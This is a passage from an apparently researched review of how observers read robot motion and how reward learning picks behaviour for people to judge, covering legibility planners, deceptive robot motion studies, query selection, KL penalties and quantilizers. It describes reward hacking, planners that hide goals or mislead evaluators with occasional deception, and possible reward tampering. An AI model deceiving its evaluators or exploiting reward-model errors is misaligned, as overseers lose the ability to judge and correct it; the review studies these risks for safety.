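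Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea online with pictures of an office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail. One group saw a roundabout path from which the robot could no longer reach the mail, so coffee would be the clear answer under the standard formula. Of 30 people, 27 said the robot was after neither. Another group saw a more direct path to the coffee, and 28 of 31 identified the goal correctly. But the researchers had told everyone that the robot might have other tasks, and had drawn a plant and a trash bin in the office. The study shows that people give up on the listed goals when they have reason to doubt the list, but it doesn't show how often they would do so without the hint.

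Another of their experiments suggests that an evaluator will find a robot's strange choice more surprising when ordinary ones were available. Twenty-two people rated the same indirect path on two maps and found it slightly more surprising on the map with more routes close to the expected one (8.2 against 7.6 out of 10, p = 0.04). A measure of surprise based only on distance from the expected plan would miss this effect.

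Under this account, explicable behavior can also mislead. If the robot's real model is not among those the observer considers, the robot can still look sensible by acting in line with one that is. Sreedharan and colleagues say that one could call this a white lie, but it strengthens the observer's false belief. An evaluator could then understand every step, feel no surprise and still be wrong about what the system will do next.

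### Planning for an observer with a limited view

Observer-aware planning makes the observer's belief part of the robot's objective. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend a framework by Miura and Zilberstein in which the planner predicts the observer's belief after each step. The robot then pays a penalty that depends on the property the designer wants:

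- For legibility, the penalty grows with the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the real goal.
- For explicability, it is the probability that the observer gives to random behavior.
- For predictability, it is the probability that the observer's best guess about the next action or state will be wrong.

In Miura and Zilberstein's version, the observer sees every state and action. Lepers and colleagues let the observer see only part of what happens, so the planner also has to track where the observer thinks the robot is. The robot can then choose the route where the observer will see it. But the planner needs an exact record of what the observer has seen, which is harder to get when the observer is a person, who may look away.

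Even with a clear view, what an observer can infer depends on where they are watching from. The original legibility formula assumes the observer sees the robot's exact position, but a swing to the right that is obvious from above may be hardly visible from the side. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) instead calculates the cost of the path as it appears in the observer's two-dimensional view. From the side, the farther of two bottles appears higher, so the robot exaggerates its motion upward to show that it is reaching for that one.

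In a test with a simulated robot arm seen from two angles, people named the right goal 20% of the time when the planner ignored their viewpoint and 44% when it took the viewpoint into account. If they were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's illustrations, both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing. Motion designed to be clear misled most of them, and correcting for the viewpoint only partly helped.

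Nikolaidis and colleagues also modeled objects that hide part of the robot's path from the observer. Changing the hidden part can't change what the observer believes, so their planner moves the robot directly through it and exaggerates the motion only where people can see it. In a test with 94 people, this made the robot's goal clearer than a path planned as if nothing were hidden.

When several people watch a robot, each may see a different part of its movement. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) score legibility for each observer using only what happens in that person's field of view, then add up the scores. Their planner can also hide the robot's goal from chosen observers by minimizing their legibility scores. A designer who can predict what an evaluator will believe can use that knowledge to inform or mislead them.

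Some newer observer models leave out cues that people could use. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) trained a system to produce motion at any chosen level of legibility, from ambiguous to very clear. Their observer model infers the goal only from the robot's position, without its speed or direction, so it would treat a hand rushing past an object like one slowing down to grasp it. They tested the system only in simulation and measured its success with formulas. The results show that the system can control legibility for this simplified observer, but not whether people would read the motion the same way.

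## What happens when readable motion is optimized without limit?

Given a formula for how people read motion, a planner can search for the motion that scores highest. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) presents such a planner for the legibility score. It starts with the most predictable path, shifts each point slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. The path soon bulges away from the object the robot doesn't want. Animators also exaggerate movement to make it easier to read, but nobody programmed the planner to do this. The bulge can keep growing as the planner raises the score, and in some cases the path becomes arbitrarily unpredictable.

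### Why the score keeps rising

In the two-goal example, with objects at (3, 4) and (−3, 4), a real observer might take the detour through (10, 0) as a sign that the robot is broken. The legibility score nevertheless ranks this path first:

| | Straight path | Path through (2.4, 0.7) | Path through (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility score at constant speed | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Length of the whole path | 5.00 | 5.85 | 18.06 |
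| Predictability relative to the straight path | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.000002 |

Sending the hand out to (100, 0) would raise the score to about 0.99, because on a longer detour the hand spends a larger share of its time far to the right, where the model's confidence is close to 1. The confidence itself hardly changes beyond (10, 0), because the distances to the two objects never differ by more than the 6 units between them.

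With the cost that Dragan and Srinivasa used, the confidence itself also keeps growing. They measured cost by squared speed added up over the movement, C(τ) = ½ ∫ |τ′(t)|² dt, so the lowest cost of reaching a goal is proportional to the squared distance to it. At a point (x, y), the squared distances to the two objects differ by (x + 3)² − (x − 3)² = 12x. Each step to the right therefore makes the real goal more probable, however far right the hand already is. The planner pushes every point on the path to the right, and the score sets no limit on how far.

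Yammanuru and colleagues note that a path can score well just by being a bad route to all the other goals. A planner that exploits this is in effect reward hacking, though a formula assigns the score instead of a human judge.

### A limit on surprise

Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy was to keep the planner where they could trust the formula. It now looks for the path that maximizes

Legibility(τ), subject to C(τ) ≤ β

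The set of allowed paths is called a trust region of predictability. Here β is the largest value of C a path may have, not the strictness multiplier from the observer model. C measures how far a path departs from what people expect, so β limits how surprising the motion can be.

Inside the region, the planner works as before. When a step would break the limit, it removes the part of the step that raises the cost and corrects any overshoot. This amounts to following the slope of

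Legibility(τ) − λC(τ)

where λ is the price of unpredictability, in points of legibility per unit of cost. In the two-goal example, with path length as the cost, the price decides which of the three paths wins:

| Price λ | Straight path | Path through (2.4, 0.7) | Path through (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.83 | **0.93** |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | **0.77** | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | **−0.23** | −0.34 | −2.68 |

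The planner recalculates λ at each step to stay within β. A designer who fixed λ instead would not know in advance how far the path would stray.

In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) explains that the limit stands in for the observer's suspicion that the robot is doing "something else", which the formula leaves out. Suppose this suspicion has the same 1% weight as the "unknown" explanation in the earlier example. If no path may be longer than 5.85 units, the detour never exceeds 0.85 units, so the real goal keeps at least exp(−0.85), or 43%, of its straight-path weight. The probability of "something else" then never rises above about 2%, whereas at (10, 0) it was almost 100%.

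### Did people get confused?

To find out how large the region should be, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 320 people online and kept 297 after removing those who gave incomplete answers or failed attention checks. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video of a dot moving toward one of two goals, and stopped it when they felt sure which goal the dot was heading for. Wrong answers scored zero, and right answers scored more the earlier they came. Each of seven groups saw a path made with a different value of β: the cost of the predictable path (labeled 0), 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320. The researchers predicted that measured legibility would rise with β and then fall.

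Every path with β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one, and average legibility peaked at β = 40. It did not fall significantly after that, even at β = 320, so at first glance the extreme exaggeration had not confused anyone.

The timing of the answers suggested otherwise. At high values of β, almost everyone either stopped the video to guess near the start or waited until the end. The test recorded only when each person answered, so it couldn't show what they believed halfway through.

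In a follow-up, Dragan and Srinivasa therefore showed 90 people only the first half of the path, with β set to 0, 40 or 320. Participants named the goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, with confidence in a wrong answer counted as negative. Confidence was higher at 40 than at 320 (t(57) = 2.43). The paper gives p = 0.45 for this result, apparently a misprint, since a t value of that size normally means p is about 0.02. Participants also believed much more strongly at 320 that the robot was heading for neither goal (t(57) = 5.7).

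There is therefore strong evidence that extreme exaggeration makes people doubt both goals, but only modest evidence that it lowers their confidence. The researchers designed the follow-up after seeing that their first test had missed the expected drop. The follow-up tested no values between 40 and 320, so the harm could begin anywhere in that range. The main experiment supports the more cautious conclusion that exaggeration beyond 40 brought no measurable benefit, which is enough for a designer.

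### A threshold for one scene

The threshold of 40 is for a dot on a flat screen with two goals. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the planner has to exaggerate more when the goals are close together or near the robot. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the predictable path, because leaning either way suggests another goal. A designer would have to test people again for each new kind of scene, or find a rule that relates the threshold to the scene's layout.

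The limit also depends on C matching what people expect. The researchers also used squared speed as C for an arm with seven joints and got sensible-looking motion, but they warned that they didn't know what people expect of such an arm. If people expect something else, a path can stay below β and still surprise them.

Exaggerated motion can still be harmful in other ways when surprise is limited. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, people would expect the robot to keep clear of an obstacle, but the legible path passes much closer to it than the predictable path does, to make the goal clearer.

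The constraint keeps the planner away from paths where the observer model is known to fail, without repairing the model. Sreedharan and colleagues later addressed the failure by adding an "unknown" explanation, but a designer still has to decide how readily observers turn to it. The researchers suggest that people who know a robot is trying to communicate may forgive an indirect route, so the instructions given to evaluators could move this threshold. It can also move as people get used to a robot.

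Some newer planners limit exaggeration by learning from examples. For *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) recorded 200 simulated movements for each of two tasks. They trained one add-on module on the most legible fifth and another on the most efficient fifth. The robot uses the legible style only if another goal lies inside an ellipse around its route, where an observer could easily mistake that goal for the intended one. Otherwise it moves efficiently. This avoids needless exaggeration, and imitating recorded movements should discourage extreme detours.

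But Jacquet Crétides and colleagues evaluated the result with formulas instead of observers. Their stand-in for legibility adds up the robot's distance from the wrong goal, weighting earlier moments more. That sum keeps rising as the robot moves farther away, so on its own it would favor the path through (10, 0) too. They combine it with an efficiency measure that penalizes long paths, but the combination doesn't show where people would start to doubt both goals.

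Pagliarani and colleagues recommend repeatedly testing robots with people, including when the goal is ambiguous or something blocks the view. They want the robot to fall back on simple, recognizable behavior outside the conditions designers have tested. An unlimited legibility planner does the opposite in an ambiguous scene, where it exaggerates its motion most.

### People rationalize motion that helps them

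In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) found a problem with setting the limit by asking people whether the motion was what they expected. They had 18 people fill tea orders with the robot HERB. The robot fetched one of four colored cups, and the person gathered ingredients from bins of the same color, so it helped to work out early which cup the robot was reaching for.

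Each person worked with the predictable and legible motion described above, and with what the researchers call functional motion, which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. Functional motion was often erratic, and the researchers deliberately picked the least legible path from a small set.

On the order where the cups were hardest to tell apart, people identified the right cup 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. They did not finish the whole order significantly sooner, partly because some looked back at the robot to check their guess. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion overall.

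People tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the predictable motion, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They did so even though the legible motion was less direct and the robot had moved predictably in the practice round. Some described the predictable motion as inefficient, or mistakenly thought it had first gone toward the wrong cup. Dragan and colleagues call this rationalization, meaning that people decided the motion that was easiest to work with was what they would have expected.

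Across all the ratings, legibility and predictability correlated at 0.91. That figure probably overstates the effect, because it includes the functional motion, which people rated low on both. Those low ratings would produce a high correlation even without rationalization.

In an online follow-up, 16 people didn't have to guess the goal. They imagined how the robot would reach for the cup, then chose which of two videos matched better. About 70% of the choices were for the predictable motion. The reported p-value of 0.0251 is exactly what a one-sided test gives for 22 of 32 choices, which suggests that each person chose twice. Two choices by one person aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. Still, it agrees with the participants' mistaken descriptions of the direct motion.

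When AI is trained on human judgments, an evaluator who says afterward that a behavior was just what they expected may mean that it was useful or easy to follow. To measure predictability, researchers have to ask people what they expect before showing them the behavior, as the online follow-up did.

People also invented purposes for the functional motion. Some thought the robot was searching for the right cup or trying to trick them, and a couple rated this motion the most intelligent of the three. Confusing behavior may therefore raise an evaluator's opinion of a system instead of prompting doubt.

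### Using the same mathematics to mislead

*An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2014) uses the same observer model to plan motion that hides the robot's goal. *Deceptive robot motion* (2015) extends the work to seven studies. With two possible goals, the most deceptive path signals the wrong goal as legibly as possible. The planner can also alternate between signaling one goal and the other, or make both seem equally likely for as long as possible.

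A limit on surprise doesn't prevent this. In the two-goal example, suppose the hand moves one unit straight toward the wrong object and then turns to the correct one. This path is about 5.82 units long and the mildly legible path is 5.85, so any length limit that allows the legible path also allows the misleading one. Just before the turn, the model assigns the real goal a probability of only 0.31. The trust region keeps motion from becoming baffling, but the planner's objective within that region determines whether the motion informs or misleads.

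In a test with 120 people recruited online, a robot arm's deceptive path led to far more wrong guesses about which bottle it was reaching for than its predictable path did. People who were fooled argued that the first movement would have been inefficient if the arm had been reaching for the other bottle, which is the reasoning the observer model describes. When the arm turned toward its real target, some thought it was adjusting its angle or grip and kept their first guess.

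In another study, 12 people played a game in which they tried to grab the bottle a robot was reaching for. After one deceptive movement, they trusted the robot less and rated it a better opponent. Only seven thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three thought its arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons.

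People do learn from repeated deception if they find out the truth. In the last study, 51 people each made six guesses and saw the robot's real goal after every guess. In the first round, a path exaggerated toward the wrong goal fooled everyone who saw it, while an ambiguous path fooled about 40% of those who saw it. By the sixth round, the exaggerated path fooled fewer people than the ambiguous one.

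A third strategy fooled people most often overall. It began with a deceptive path and then chose at random between deceptive and honest ones. People continued to trust the robot's signals because the signals were sometimes right. With fewer than 20 people per strategy and only six rounds, the study can't show how long this would last. But it suggests that occasional deception is harder for evaluators to learn from than constant deception, even when they see the outcome every time.

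## Can people be asked only about behavior they can judge?

People can judge only a small sample of what a policy might do, so a developer has to decide what to show them. In active learning, an algorithm chooses by searching for the question, or query, whose answer should improve the reward model most. Like the search for legible motion, this search can select behavior that makes no sense to people. It can also select two behaviors too similar for people to tell apart.

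### Questions too close to call

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe a household robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 meters per second. A popular method called volume removal picks the question that should rule out the most possible preferences, so the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. A reliable answer would cut the range in half, but people can't see the difference. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same movement twice gets the highest possible score under volume removal. The method works in practice because its search usually stops at another question before finding this useless one.

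Their alternative is to choose the question with the largest information gain:

Information gain = H(q | Q) − E_ω[ H(q | ω, Q) ]

- Q is the pair of behaviors on show, and q is the person's answer.
- ω is a set of weights describing what the person cares about. The robot doesn't know ω, but it has a belief about which values are likely.
- H is uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.
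- E_ω is an average over the robot's belief about ω.

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's preferences exactly. That remainder comes from the person's difficulty in choosing, so subtracting it penalizes questions the person would find hard.

Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, equally likely: the person's ideal speed is either 2 or 8 meters per second. Each meter per second away from the ideal costs one unit of reward, and a broken glass costs four. The choice rule that Christiano and colleagues used for their reward model then gives these values:

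| Question | Picks the first option if the ideal is 2 | Picks the first option if the ideal is 8 | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if preferences were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s? | 55% | 45% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 7 m/s? | 98% | 2% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 5 m/s, without or with breaking a glass? | 98% | 98% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 0 or 10 m/s? | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

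Volume removal gives the first two questions the same score because the score depends only on how evenly the robot predicts the answers will split. Information gain rules out the first question because the person would be guessing, and the third because the robot can already predict the answer.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal by testing 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. People rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also saw significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart with information gain, and preferred the behavior the robot learned from it. The comparison makes information gain look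 slightly better than it is, because volume removal is unusually bad at producing easy questions. With simulated users, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing questions at random.

Later work confirms that people struggle to tell near-identical pairs apart. In *DAPPER* (2025), human participants judged about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. One remedy is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues add this answer to their choice rule, with a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person notices. At δ = 1, the value in their simulations, the rule predicts that someone comparing two equally good options will answer "about equal" 46% of the time. The simulated users made fewer wrong choices when they had this option.

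But the formula counts a choice as hard only when the two options are about equally good. If their rewards are far apart, it counts the choice as easy, however strange the options look. That is why the last question in the table scores highest, where one arm never moves and the other reaches for the plate at 36 kilometers per hour.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their model of the person limits how well their approach works. They also let a designer subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and prove that the robot should stop asking once no question's gain exceeds its penalty. In their simulations, they used a penalty that favored pairs differing mainly in one respect, which should be easier to interpret. A designer could penalize unfamiliar behavior in the same way, but would first need a measure of how unfamiliar it is to the evaluator.

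### Inventing behavior to ask about

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a limit on strangeness into the search itself. Their method, ReQueST, invents trajectories for people to judge, so that a system can learn about a crash without having one. It works as follows:

1. The system records what happens in its training environment, without any rewards. In the experiments, it mostly took random actions.
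2. A generative model learns from these recordings to estimate p(τ), the likelihood of a trajectory τ.
3. The system uses the model to invent new trajectories, and a user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their average serves as the reward model. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the user is satisfied with its predictions.
5. The system starts to act in the real environment, planning with the generative model and the reward model.

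Each round of step 3 produces one trajectory for each of four objectives J:

- Maximum uncertainty finds behavior on which the four networks disagree.
- Maximum predicted reward finds behavior that the reward model may be overrating, so that the user can correct it before a policy exploits it.
- Minimum predicted reward finds behavior that the model considers unsafe, which is rare in ordinary recordings.
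- Maximum novelty finds behavior unlike anything the user has labeled.

For each objective, ReQueST looks for the trajectory that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here λ sets how heavily the search penalizes unrealistic trajectories. A trajectory that is ten times less likely than another must score 2.3λ points more on J to be chosen over it. With λ = 0, realism has no effect on the search. A high λ keeps the search close to what could really happen, but may also keep it from finding anything interesting.

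This realism term penalizes impossible behavior, though, not unfamiliar behavior. The likelihood p(τ) multiplies the probability of the starting state by the probability that each action leads to the next state, but it doesn't include the probability of the actions themselves. A car that vanishes and reappears therefore gets a low score, while a car that carries out a bizarre maneuver within the laws of physics does not. AlphaGo's 37th move, which was legal but baffling, wouldn't get a low score either.

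### How much realism worked best?

Reddy and colleagues varied λ on three tasks and got a different answer on each:

| Task | Change between training and test | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | Digits 5 to 9 in training, 0 to 4 in the test | Intermediate λ |
| Moving to a goal while avoiding a trap | Start in the opposite corner, near the trap | λ = 0 |
| Car Racing, a video game seen from above | None | λ = ∞ |

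At λ = ∞, every state after the first had to match the generative model's prediction. In the navigation task, the researchers tried only λ = 0 and λ = ∞. They had designed the task as a sanity check in which λ = 0 should do better, so its success there doesn't show that unrealistic questions are generally better.

The task does show how such questions can help. An agent starting in the lower left corner rarely came across the trap in the upper right. ReQueST could have the user label a jump from the start to any point on the map, although the agent could move only about a hundredth of the map's width per step. After the first labels, the reward model predicted that going up and to the right was good even beyond the goal. Searching for the behavior with the highest predicted reward exposed this mistake, and the user's labels corrected it. The final agent never entered the trap, while agents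 trained on questions about real behavior failed 75% of the time.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that realistic questions make sense where strange scenes are hard to interpret. Their Car Racing experiment couldn't test whether unrealistic questions confuse people, because its users were all simulated, with a program assigning labels from the task's true reward. Realistic questions may have worked better because the car met the same kinds of scene in training and in the test, so labels for impossible scenes were of little use.

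The simulated labels may have been unreliable. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) argues that a program can't provide the labels in place of a person here, because the game's reward formula applies to the real game and not to a learned imitation of it.

The researchers looked at the invented trajectories in Car Racing and found them incomprehensible even at high λ, so they had to start each one from a real scene and restrict how later scenes could change. This observation is useful because they knew the task well, but it doesn't measure how often evaluators err. Impossible events can also be easy to judge. In the navigation task, a person could probably have labeled the impossible jumps as well as the program did, since only the landing point mattered.

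### Real people and blurry video

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried ReQueST with paid contractors instead of simulated users. The agent had a first-person view of a three-dimensional arena, where it had to collect apples without falling off the edge. In another version, it had to avoid touching blocks that controlled its reward signal.

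Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arenas to provide recordings for the generative model. Labeling took 10 hours. A contractor watched short generated clips and drew a curve, called a reward sketch, to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 came from searches for the highest and lowest predicted reward.

ReQueST worked reasonably well. In the arena with the edge, its agent collected two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard reinforcement learning agent. The standard agent collected all three apples, but fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. All the falls in ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring.

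Rahtz and colleagues report that video quality affected label quality. Apples appeared and disappeared, and longer clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colors. Contractors struggled to judge the distance to an apple consistently, and the researchers believe the blurry video made this harder. They didn't compare labels for sharp and blurry clips, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also note that the agent's failures could come directly from the imperfect model that generated the video, because the agent used the same model to plan.

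Their instructions to contractors had another problem. On a scale from −10 to 10, contractors were to draw −10 near the edge and 0 when no apple was in view or the video was too blurry to read. An unreadable scene thus got the same label as a harmless view of a wall. The agent planned by imagining 128 possible futures and picking the one with the highest predicted reward. If the reward model learned these labels accurately, the agent would prefer a future that became too blurry to read over one in which it could see itself approaching the edge.

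In this experiment, every invented clip followed the generative model's predictions, as with λ = ∞. The results show that people can give useful labels on imperfect but fairly realistic video. The experiment didn't test how people would judge the unrealistic trajectories that λ = 0 produces.

### The dilemma

If people are asked only about behavior they can judge, the reward model gets no labels for behavior they can't. It still scores that behavior, but the scores are guesses, and optimization can lead the policy to behavior that the model scores too highly. The navigation agents that never learned about the trap had this problem.

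The same thing can happen with physical robots. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) explain in *Asking Smarter Questions* that letting a robot perform arbitrary movements for people to judge is unsafe. A safety filter would solve this, but people would then see only acceptable behavior, and reward models trained on such data give too much reward to behavior that people reject.

Unfamiliar behavior is harder for people to judge, and learned simulators make this problem worse. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. When a policy finds a new strategy, evaluators may therefore have to judge less familiar behavior from less accurate video. One system in the survey feeds the new policy's experience back into the simulator, which should make the video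 more accurate but doesn't make the strategy easier to understand.

Some gaps in the labels are harmless. When Rahtz and colleagues retrained their system without any recordings in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, the agent was about as safe as before. People had labeled the approach to the danger as bad, which was enough to keep the agent away. This works only when people can see the agent approaching the danger. In the researchers' counterexample, a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the robot opens its grip, so there is almost no approach for a person to label.

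They also point out that ReQueST assumes people can recognize an unsafe state when they see one. Future systems might tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognize, and then even perfect video and the right question wouldn't produce a correct label.

### Unusual situations, sensible behavior

Some recent methods try to make informative questions easier to answer. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) changes the environment instead of making the behavior stranger. It samples several possible sets of preferences from the robot's current belief and works out the best behavior for each. It then searches for an imagined environment where these behaviors differ in the most informative way, for example one where a grass path has become gravel. The person is then asked to compare two routes that are both sensible, even though the environment is unusual.

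A rival method showed random movements in random environments. With simulated users, it was the only rival using random environments that CRED failed to beat on a delivery task, partly because its movements didn't have to reach the goal and so covered more possibilities. With 25 real participants, each answering six questions per task for each method, CRED did better on that task:

| Median result | CRED | Random movements and environments |
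|---|---|---|
| Correlation of learned and intended reward, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Correlation of learned and intended reward, tabletop task | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

All these differences were significant except the one in tabletop accuracy. These results are the best evidence here that tests with simulated users can miss the problems confusing questions cause. They aren't conclusive, because the two methods' questions also differed in how much a correct answer would reveal, and only the human test stopped after six questions.

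Merker and colleagues instead tell people what to look at. Their robot learns from demonstrations first and asks questions afterward. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that demonstrations should come before questions. But a person demonstrating how to carry a mug may watch a laptop and neglect the distance to a bystander. The robot discards what it learned about the neglected feature, asks questions about it, and tells the person to focus on it.

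In a study with 12 people, both the corrected starting belief and the explanation improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each). People also found questions with explanations easier and less demanding. The researchers had told the robot which features were neglected, so the study didn't measure the harm from a wrong diagnosis. Explanations can also make people focus on one feature, so their answers don't show how they would trade it off against the others. In some of the simulations, performance rose at first and then declined as such answers accumulated. One participant was unsure how much priority the named feature should have.

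Kazantzidis and colleagues let a person choose the behavior. In their version of the racing game, the user drives a car inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, deliberately including dangerous moments. A person then compares clips from these drives and says whether each is safe. In experiments with real users, this took much less computation than optimizing the questions, and sometimes led to better driving. People should also find human driving easier to follow. But the user drives before there is a reward model, so they can't target its mistakes, and the clips include only dangers the user thought of.

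These studies are small, and some tests with human labelers provide little evidence about ordinary evaluators. In *CLARIFY* (2025), which presents a method for handling ambiguous questions, the researchers labeled the clips themselves. They knew the tasks well, so they were less likely than other people to be confused.

Evaluators also need a way to say that they can't judge what they are seeing. If they answer "about equal" instead, the reward model learns that the two behaviors are similarly good. A developer could record "can't tell" separately and leave those clips out of the training data. But the reward model would still assign them a score, and a policy could exploit that score unless the developer also restricted the policy.

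## Does staying close to known behavior keep a policy judgeable?

Developers usually keep a policy close to a base policy whose behavior they already know, to stop it from exploiting a reward model's mistakes. For a language model, the base policy is typically an earlier version trained to imitate human writing. Staying close to the base policy helps evaluators only if they can judge what it does and if small departures don't add up to a large one over a long trajectory.

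### The KL penalty

The usual measure of distance between a policy π and a base policy π₀ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[ log π(τ) − log π₀(τ) ]

This is an average over the trajectories that the new policy produces. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat. If the base policy does something once in 100 attempts, a new policy that always does it has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. For something the base policy does once in 10,000 attempts, the divergence is 9.2 nats. Training with a KL penalty maximizes

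E_π[ r(τ) ] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where r(τ) is the reward and β is the price of one nat (not the β of the robot planner). The best policy under this objective is

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

Training therefore multiplies the base policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. If one trajectory scores β points more than another, training raises its probability relative to the other by a factor of about 2.7. Any trajectory with zero probability under the base policy still has zero probability after training. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the formula as a belief update, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. Without the KL penalty, training would concentrate the model on its highest-scoring outputs.

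The formula makes no distinction between accurate rewards and mistaken ones. In the earlier selection example, unfamiliar behavior was no better on average than familiar behavior, but the evaluator's errors on it were 30 times larger. Suppose a base policy produces unfamiliar behavior 1% of the time and training rewards judged value:

| Price β | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.17 | 4.1 | 24.6 |
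| Share of unfamiliar behavior | 3% | 47% | almost 100% |
| Average judged value | 0.6 | 5.3 | 20 |
| Average true value | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| True value at the same divergence, familiar behavior only | 0.6 | 2.9 | 7.0 |

True value rises as the penalty weakens, because the errors here are independent of true value and follow bell curves. But the policy moves almost entirely into behavior that the evaluator can't judge. Large errors make high scores easier to reach there, so the policy gains more reward per nat of divergence than it would by improving familiar behavior. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't control whether the policy moves toward or away from the competence region.

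### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit, in which a "quantilizer" ranks the base policy's actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). With q = 0.1, it picks from the best-scoring tenth.

The quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the base policy's probability and scales it up to total 1, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's. If the base policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 1,000. It reaches that limit if every disastrous action scores in the top tenth. The developer needs to know only that the base policy rarely takes dangerous actions, not which actions those are.

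In the selection example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose unfamiliar behavior about 3% of the time and get an average true value of about 1.7, compared with 0.8 for picking the best of 10,000. With q = 0.001, about 98% of its choices would be unfamiliar, and the average would fall to about 0.6.

According to *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), the guarantee holds however much the score overrates actions, provided there is a limit to how much it underrates them. Without that limit, the low-scoring actions that a quantilizer discards might include the ones that made the base policy acceptable. If the score can be wrong without limit in both directions, only plain imitation of the base policy has a guarantee.

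Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with misleading scores, using 380 to 3,835 recordings of human play per game. Agents trained to maximize the score exploited it in all three games. The pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than these agents, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, where a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward. In pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers were approximate because Carey trained them to imitate the best-scoring recordings.

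MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes ten actions separately with q = 0.1, a trajectory can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base policy. The factor is 10,000 after four actions, so a disaster that the base policy causes once in 10,000 attempts could become certain. Quantilizing whole trajectories keeps the factor at 10, but the developer then has to generate and score whole trajectories.

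*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model as the base policy. Each choice takes about 1/q samples, so stricter selection quickly requires much more compute. A model prompted to write as a good and capable person might also imitate someone who only claims to be good, or a deceptive AI. Drawing more samples makes such a rare output more likely to be selected.

### Selecting among a model's own answers

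Developers often use best-of-N, a method similar to quantilization that generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. No answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was in a single draw, so N = 10 gives the same limit as q = 0.1.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a hacking threshold for such methods, the point beyond which true reward falls even though the score and the KL divergence keep rising. One remedy is soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. As N grows, its choices approach those of the KL-penalized policy.

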